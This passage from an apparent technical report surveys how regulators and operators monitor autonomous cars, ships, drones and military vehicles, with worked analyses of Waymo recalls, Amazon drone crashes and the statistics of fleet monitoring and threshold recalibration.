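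The drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to a report of the forum's March session reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes the required safety case as claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free from unreasonable risk. UN News reports that the manufacturer must also have its safety management audited, show that its simulations and other test environments are credible, and fit each vehicle with a recorder for safety data. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

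This approach suits learned software because developers would soon train for a fixed test course, and no course could contain every situation on the road. But the result depends on the skill of the people who review the safety case. Two authorities could reach different conclusions from the same evidence, and under the 1958 agreement the more lenient approval would be valid in both countries.

The continuous monitoring that UN News describes covers the fleet after deployment. The rules also require safe fallback manoeuvres when the system needs them, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* by the law firm Bennett Jones. A car can start such a manoeuvre only if something on board detects the problem, so the manufacturer also needs an on-board monitor and has to show in the safety case that it works. Bennett Jones also lists a prohibition on self-modifying systems.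 Even without this prohibition, a controller that kept learning on the road would be hard to assess, because it would soon differ from the version the authority approved.

### Unfinished business in the UN rules

Officials were already discussing changes in October 2026. Most of the proposals, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, concern problems that affect monitors:

- Britain found requirements in the regulation that have no matching instructions for assessing them. An authority may therefore have no agreed way to check whether a car complies.
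- Japan wants to consider whether end-to-end systems need requirements of their own, because it is difficult to see how they reach a decision or to find the cause of an accident afterwards.
- Britain also suggested possible rules for what a car must do when the remote help it expects does not arrive. Such a rule would have been relevant to the Waymo cars that waited at junctions during the San Francisco power cut.
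- The Netherlands proposed auditing how manufacturers manage data, training and changes to their models, partly so that an authority need not approve every model update again.

The Dutch proposal would let manufacturers correct faults faster. But an audit of a company's procedures cannot show that a particular retrained network still detects pedestrians, so the safety case should include new test results for each retrained network and its monitors.

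Another British paper considers approving a driving system separately from the car. An authority could then assess a supplier's software once for several models. The paper warns that companies might withhold information and that legal responsibility could be unclear. Both risks are serious for a monitor, since its margins depend on the actual car's brakes and sensors. The working group must produce final drafts of its amendments by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

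### European, British and American law

EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets binding rules for approving fully automated vehicles. It requires manufacturers to operate a safety management system, and vehicles to recognise the limits of their operational design domain (ODD) and respond to faults. As adopted in 2022, it covered only vehicles built in small series. Member states still control traffic law and local permission, so approval alone does not determine where a vehicle may drive.

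Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles designed to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It makes a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, responsible for how an authorised vehicle drives. The government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. In *UN automated driving regulation*, Gardner (2026) expects the UN rules to help bring automated vehicles to British roads. Britain's authority will need detailed evidence about monitors to apply either the Act or the UN rules.

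American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. NHTSA does not approve a car before sale, but it can investigate defects and seek recalls afterwards. In July 2026 it began consulting on an update to its voluntary guidance for automated driving, with possible chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and continuous safety monitoring. GlobalAutoRegs gives 31 July 2027 as the planned end of the comment period, so the final guidance will probably not appear soon. A US vote for the UN rules does not by itself change US requirements, because NHTSA would have to put the rules through domestic rulemaking.

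States decide who may operate on their roads. California requires permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles, and a company that carries paying passengers also needs one from the California Public Utilities Commission. The state has used this power to suspend Cruise's permits. Texas, where Avride operates, long had few special requirements, but in 2025 it passed a law that requires state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles. An operator can therefore have to provide quite different evidence in two states for the same software.

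### The IMO code for ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its first code for autonomous and remotely operated ships, the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, in May 2026. The code is non-mandatory and uses "should" in its provisions for ships and operators, but a government can still make compliance a condition for ships under its flag.

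The code applies to cargo ships, and the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) puts the lower limit at 500 gross tonnage. The illustrative survey boat and the 17-ton *Sim2Sea* vessel are far too small to be covered. The IMO invites governments to apply the code to smaller vessels as far as practicable, so an authority might still use it as a model for approving them.

Its central monitoring provision is that an autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is operating within its ODD. The code separates this from the operational envelope, which describes what the ship as a whole can safely do. The difference determines how the ship responds:

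| Situation | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One system leaves its ODD, but the ship stays within its envelope | The radar fails in clear weather, and the cameras are good enough to continue | The ship continues in a degraded state |
| The ship leaves its envelope | Fog then blinds the cameras | The ship enters a prepared fallback state, such as holding position |
| The fallback state fails | The current is too strong for the thrusters | The operator activates a contingency plan |

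This arrangement is sensible because a ship that stopped whenever a single system left its operational design domain (ODD) could create dangers in a busy channel. It also gives assessors something specific to test. Operators should get an alert when a critical system is about to leave its ODD, when the ship enters a fallback state, and when it needs a fallback state but cannot enter one. Depending on the risk assessment, more than one independent fallback should be available at any time.

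An ODD check would not reveal that a camera network had missed a buoy in clear weather. The code's chapter on software comes closer to addressing this problem. Under it, crew and remote operators should be able to verify the accuracy of the system's output at any time, but the code does not specify how. A remote operator who sees only the network's list of objects cannot notice a missing buoy, so the designers would also have to provide the camera images or an independent radar picture.

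Several other provisions correspond closely to good monitoring practice:

- The means of overriding the navigation system should be simple, immediate and independent of that system.
- The navigation system should continuously compare the ship's progress with the voyage plan.
- The operator should monitor the radio link against stated requirements, and the ship should enter a fallback state when necessary.
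- Systems should keep data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions.

Under the code, software should also be explainable for all decision-making processes. A strict reading of this would be very hard for an end-to-end network to meet. But the same passage refers to staff understanding the technology and to auditable data sources and design documents, which a developer can provide. National authorities will have to decide how strictly to read the passage, and they may not agree.

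### The human master

Every ship under the code has a human master who is responsible for it and has the means to intervene. The master may work from a remote operations centre, but must be on board if anyone else is. Crew and remote operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" from autonomous functions, and should have ample time and information to do so.

Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, sees a contradiction in the code, which defines an autonomous function as one that works without human intervention yet requires human oversight. She also questions the requirement for a minimum crew on board in the advanced draft she analysed. The final text resolves this second objection by allowing remote operators to fill the required posts.

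Software can choose a heading without help while a person keeps the power to change it, as the operator did on the *Sim2Sea* boat. However, a remote operator who has been watching other ships may need a minute or more to understand a new situation. At 8 m/s a vessel covers 480 m in a minute, so the monitor has to alert the operator much earlier than it would an attentive navigator on the bridge.

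IMO recognises that the number of ships per remote centre matters. If an authority has approved a remote centre for one ship, adding a second may require a review of the original assumptions. Ideally, that review would cover the worst case, when several ships need help at once.

### The timetable for a mandatory code

According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), its Maritime Safety Committee is due to set up a group in December 2026 to develop a framework for an experience-building phase, in which governments will collect data on how ships use the voluntary code. Work on the mandatory version is planned for 2028, with adoption expected by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032.

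The classification society DNV gives 2032 as the earliest date for the mandatory code. Its *IMO MSC 111* (2026) adds that the committee may need to revisit the timetable, and that governments can adopt the code before the experience-building phase is complete. Early adoption could avoid a long delay, but it would weaken the reason for having the phase. The provisions on fallback states and remote masters have little operating experience behind them and are the most likely to need correction.

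Ordinary maritime law still applies. An autonomous ship must follow the collision regulations whether or not its government uses the code, and it has no special privileges over conventional ships.

### Defence vehicles

Military vehicles mostly fall outside these civil rules. The IMO code, for example, excludes warships and other government ships on non-commercial service. Armed forces therefore set their own requirements, such as Britain's Defence Standard 00-56, which requires safety cases for military systems. They also publish less of the evidence.

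In the United States, Directive 3000.09, reissued in 2023, covers autonomy in weapon systems but not unarmed vehicles. It requires realistic testing and a design that lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. A weapon system should also complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it should stop or request further instructions. A monitor can check a time limit and a boundary much as it checks the quadrotor's fence, but checking whether the system has identified the right target is harder.

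## Monitoring fleets in service and correcting faults

A fleet in service soon covers more distance than any test programme, so it reveals faults that were too rare to find beforehand. The operator needs a procedure for correcting them, which usually has seven steps:

1. Record what each vehicle sensed, decided and did.
2. Look for events that recur across vehicles.
3. Restrict operation where the fault could cause harm.
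4. Find the cause.
5. Change the software.
6. Test the new version, including on recordings of the original events.
7. Check in service that the fault has become rarer.

The restriction comes before the diagnosis because finding a cause can take weeks, and in the meantime every vehicle with the same software is likely to make the same mistake.

### What to record

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated Waymo cars that had passed stopped school buses, and its questions to the company are a useful guide to what a vehicle should log. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for the exact software version in each incident, whether the car was inside its operational design domain (ODD), and when it requested remote help. NHTSA also asked for video from at least 30 seconds before the violation until 30 seconds after it, synchronised with the car's planned paths and its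 predictions of other road users' movements.

To find out why a learned controller made a decision, engineers also need to be able to run it again on the same inputs:

| Record | What engineers can find out |
|---|---|
| Software version, network parameters and monitor thresholds | Which controller and monitor were running |
| Sensor data exactly as the network received them | Whether the network repeats its decision |
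| The network's memory of earlier images | Whether something no longer in view influenced the decision |
| Detected objects, predicted movements and planned paths | Whether the error began in perception, prediction or planning |
| Monitor scores, even when there was no alarm | How close the monitor came to raising one |
| Command requested, command sent and measured motion | Whether a safety filter changed the command and whether the vehicle followed it |
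| Remote questions and answers, with times | Whether a person's advice caused the action |

A vehicle's clocks have to be synchronized. If the planner's clock is 0.2 seconds ahead of the camera's, a car travelling at 15 m/s will appear to have made its decision 3 m from where it did.

A car that produces 1 gigabyte of sensor data a second would fill 3.6 terabytes an hour, so most vehicles can't keep everything. They can hold the last minute or two in memory and save it when something happens. If only alarms and collisions trigger a save, events the monitor missed are lost, and those are the ones the operator most needs. The vehicle should also save random samples and every encounter of certain kinds, such as each stopped school bus. NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each car had encountered, because calculating a failure rate requires that number.

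### What US companies must report

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) has required crash reports in its current form since 16 June 2025. It applies if the automated system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, so a company cannot leave out a crash because the software handed over control at the last moment. For driverless systems, the deadlines are:

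| Crash on a public road | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Somebody dies or goes to hospital, a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle needs towing | Five days after the company learns of it |
| Other crashes with property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | The 15th of the following month |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle was the only one involved or struck another vehicle or object | The 15th of the following month |

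Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day. NHTSA used to require a report within one day for the most serious crashes. Roach (2026), in *Supporting Statements Part A*, explains that the agency relaxed this deadline because companies had to keep staff available at weekends, while its own follow-up often began several days later. The change seems reasonable, since the reports are mainly meant to reveal patterns.

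Companies can ask to keep confidential the software version, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain (ODD), and the description of what happened. An outsider would need this information to work out whether one update had caused a group of crashes.

The order covers only crashes, so a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anything doesn't trigger a report. Media reports prompted NHTSA's first school-bus investigation, according to the agency's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025).

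### Patterns across vehicles

Operators therefore have to count events that cause no damage. If an operator tracks 50 kinds of event, each of which normally happens once a week across the fleet, about one of them will reach four or more by chance every week. A count that high can be a false alarm even though, as with the quadrotor's fence interventions, it looks like a good reason to investigate. Engineers can reduce these false alarms by applying a cumulative-sum test to the weekly counts, or by checking whether the events share a software version, a place or a manoeuvre.

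A regulator can also find patterns across companies. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA told developers it had found a clear pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders.

### The flooded-road recall

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going.

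Perception had worked, so a monitor that checks for unfamiliar images or perception errors would have helped little. A residual monitor would probably have raised an alarm only when the water began to affect the car's motion. The best way to catch this fault was to check the planned trajectory against a rule that the car must stop before any water of unknown depth. At 40 mph (17.9 m/s), with wet-road braking of 4 m/s² and a half-second reaction time, the car needs 49 m to stop, so the rule works only if the car detects the water from at least that far away.

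The same day, Waymo in effect narrowed the ODD by using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from higher-speed roads when and where flooding was likely. It also suspended its service in the city. Transport Topics (2026) reports that the cars later drove there again without customers before rides restarted.

Four days after the incident, Waymo decided to recall the software on 3,791 vehicles. Such a recall formally notifies the regulator of a safety defect and its correction. Waymo owns all the cars and updates them itself, so none has to visit a workshop. The company was still developing the final remedy when it filed the notice in May. The restrictions were a good temporary measure because they did not depend on a full diagnosis, but they would not protect a car from a burst water main on a dry day.

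### The construction-zone recall

Waymo's next recall, of 3,871 vehicles, followed 13 events in which cars drove into freeway construction zones. The company reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones, once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. It also reports that on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed off a lane. There were no collisions or injuries, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*.

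Twelve of the 13 events happened on two days. One human driver missing a sign is little evidence that the next driver will miss it, but cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place, so the single event on 11 April was a serious warning. Waymo's safety committee began meeting about the Phoenix events on 20 April, the day after the other five happened.

Waymo then restricted freeway driving until it had improved its cars' awareness of closures and their response to them. It attributes the Bay Area events, which happened the following month, to software that wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Better information about planned closures would not stop a car that recognises the cones but still drives between them.

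The two groups of events also need different monitors. The Phoenix closures were planned, so software could have compared each route with the road authority's list of closures and caught the error even if the perception software missed every sign. In the Bay Area, a rule against crossing a line of cones could have rejected the plan if the car had detected the cones. If it had not, a separate lidar check for evenly spaced objects might have helped. The cone rule would need a lower priority than avoiding a crash, since a car may occasionally have to swerve between cones.

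Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, started updating its cars on 16 June and began resuming freeway service on 25 June. The new software recognises construction zones better and gives them higher priority. The software also slows the car when it might be in a construction zone, which is sensible because the precaution doesn't depend on a definite detection.

### The school-bus recall

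The school-bus fault began with a software update, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | A new release changes how the cars predict what other road users intend to do |
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the release broadly |
| 22 September | In the first known case, a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on |
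| October | Engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the cause |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue an urgent update |
| 5–17 November | The cars receive the update |
| 2 December | Waymo decides to conduct a recall |

The cars already had a feature that kept them out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After the change to the prediction software, the system sometimes classed a car waiting for a bus as blocking it, and the car drove on to clear the way. Tests of the prediction software alone would probably not have revealed this, because the fault came from how that software interacted with the existing feature.

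A simple rule could have caught the fault: once the car has stopped for a school bus, it must stay there until the bus has switched off its red lights and retracted its stop arm. This rule doesn't require predicting what the bus will do. Engineers could also have replayed recorded bus encounters through the new release and looked for plans to move off too early.

Waymo's fleet monitoring detected the rise in events, and its engineers found the cause within about six weeks of the first one. But Waymo's chronology lists no restriction on operation like those it imposed in the flood and freeway cases. The school district in Austin, Texas, had asked the company to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, NHTSA official Topka (2025) asked in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether Waymo had done so or planned to. Stopping for a few hours a day until the company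 had shown that the update worked would have been a small sacrifice.

### Whether the school-bus update worked

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its updated cars handled school buses better than human drivers do. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that the Austin school district had recorded 19 violations, five of them after Waymo assured it on 5 November that updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the update, because some cars did not receive it until 17 November. Investigators would need to know which software version each car was running.

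At least one later violation had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car stopped correctly for a bus and sent a remote agent a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The agent wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Preventing this requires the check on remote advice recommended earlier, because correcting how the car determines whether it is blocking a bus would not prevent it.

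On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a review of the recall of 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The agency said it did so because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the update, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

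Neither statement shows whether the update worked. The first known event came eight weeks before Waymo finished the update, and the period afterwards could be as long as 50 weeks. If there were ten incidents a week before the update and two a week after it, there would be 80 in the first eight weeks and 100 in the next 50. Most incidents would then have come after the update, even though it cut the weekly rate by 80%. The absence of citations is also weak evidence, because the police cite only the violations they learn of, and most schools close for the summer.

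A better measure is the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, separated by software version and cause. If the old version failed in one encounter in 1,000, about 3,000 encounters without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the new one is better. Showing that it is ten times better would take about 30,000 such encounters. NHTSA will review whether the remedy was adequate, and even a large improvement may not be enough when the remaining failures endanger children.

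### Amazon's drone crashes

A software update also contributed to the crashes of two Amazon MK30 delivery drones during testing in Oregon in December 2024, according to Bloomberg's account in Claims Journal, *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). Faulty lidar readings caused the software to register the drones as landed. One drone then cut power to its propellers at 217 feet (66 m), and the other did so at 183 feet four minutes later.

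The NTSB found that the probable cause of one of the crashes was a wrong altitude indication from a recent software update, which led to a loss of engine power, according to the copy of its record on RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. The role of rain is less clear. Bloomberg reported that the update had made the sensors more prone to error in rain, but Flying's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* notes that the NTSB's final report records no rain in the area that day.

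None of these accounts mentions learned software. The reported fault was in measuring altitude and deciding when to switch off the motors, so the crashes are evidence about updates and monitoring, not about learned controllers.

A consistency check could have prevented the crashes. A drone cannot descend 66 m between one reading and the next, so the software should not have accepted a reading of zero. A safer rule would allow the motors to stop only when two independent height measurements show that the drone is on the ground. The software has to check this before it cuts the power, because a drone that falls from 66 m hits the ground in less than four seconds. The previous model had a backup sensor that the MK30 lacks, and Bloomberg suggests it might have helped. DroneXL's *Why Amazon MK30 Drones Crashed* (2025) reports that the US aviation regulator approved corrected software in March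 2025. Amazon said the drones now used several sensor inputs but declined to explain how.

Operators also need a way to stop the rest of a fleet quickly. The Oregon crashes were four minutes apart, and in Tolleson a second drone hit the crane after the first. After an unexplained loss, other drones with the same software or on the same route should automatically hold, divert or land, whichever is safe.

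### The US Navy's drone boats

In August 2025, Reuters reported two accidents in US Navy tests of drone boats. In one, off California, a boat stalled and another hit its side and ran over its deck. In the other, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. An unnamed source told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including a breakdown in communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software.

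That explanation is plausible, but it rests on one person's account rather than a published investigation. Reuters also did not establish that a learned controller was involved.

The accidents require different checks. To avoid hitting a stalled boat, a moving boat needs its own obstacle detection and a rule that accounts for its stopping distance. For towing, an independent lock should block all thrust until the crew releases it, whatever commands the autonomy software sends. A monitor on the link between the two systems should also check that each message is recent and that the boat is in a mode that allows it to obey.

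### What crash rates leave out

Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the school-bus recall, it also said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Waymo knew of no collisions caused by the school-bus fault, so the fault would not have appeared in its crash rate.

A low crash rate also doesn't show that a monitor works. Suppose the controller in one fleet makes a dangerous error on one trip in 1,000, and its monitor stops 90% of them. In another fleet, the controller makes such an error on one trip in 10,000, and its monitor stops none. Both fleets have one uncorrected error in 10,000 trips. If the same share of these errors leads to crashes, the fleets will have the same crash rate, even though only the first fleet's monitor prevents any crashes.

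Crash rates can also change when the reporting rules change. The 2025 amendment removed some minor crashes from the monthly reports. NHTSA also notes that companies sometimes confused driverless systems with driver assistance in earlier reports.

To measure how many dangerous errors a monitor detects, the operator has to examine trips on which it raised no alarm. Suppose a monitor catches 900 dangerous errors in a million trips. Reviewers check a random 10,000 of the trips without an alarm and find one missed error. This suggests about 100 missed errors in the million trips and a detection rate of 90%. But with only one missed error in the sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 62% to nearly 100%. Reviewing more trips would narrow the range, and so would choosing riskier trips, as long as the calculation corrects for that choice.

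### Recalibrating after an update

Updating a vehicle's software can make a monitor less reliable even if the monitor stays the same, because the new software may control the vehicle differently. This applies both to thresholds set from recorded journeys and to monitors that read a network's internal values.

In the earlier example, an alarm threshold of 3 gave the driverless car 49 false alarms an hour. If an update makes the driving rougher and the normal residuals grow by 20%, the same threshold gives about 224 false alarms an hour.

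An update that makes the residuals 20% smaller leaves the threshold higher than it needs to be. This is easier to overlook, because false alarms fall to about three an hour and the monitor appears to have improved. If a fault holds the residual at an average of 3 on the old scale, the monitor still misses it in half of all readings. Lowering the threshold to 2.4 would restore the original false-alarm rate and cut the misses to about 23%.

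After each update, engineers should recalculate the thresholds from journeys with the new software and repeat the fault-injection tests. They can then release the update to a small part of the fleet and keep the old version on the rest, which makes it easier to compare the two and to go back if something is wrong.

The trial has to include the situations that matter, so it is safer to end it after a set number of encounters with each one than after a set number of days. If 50 cars make 20 trips a day each, a fault that appears on one trip in 1,000 has a 95% chance of showing up within three days. A fault that appears only beside a stopped school bus could go undetected for weeks, particularly during school holidays.
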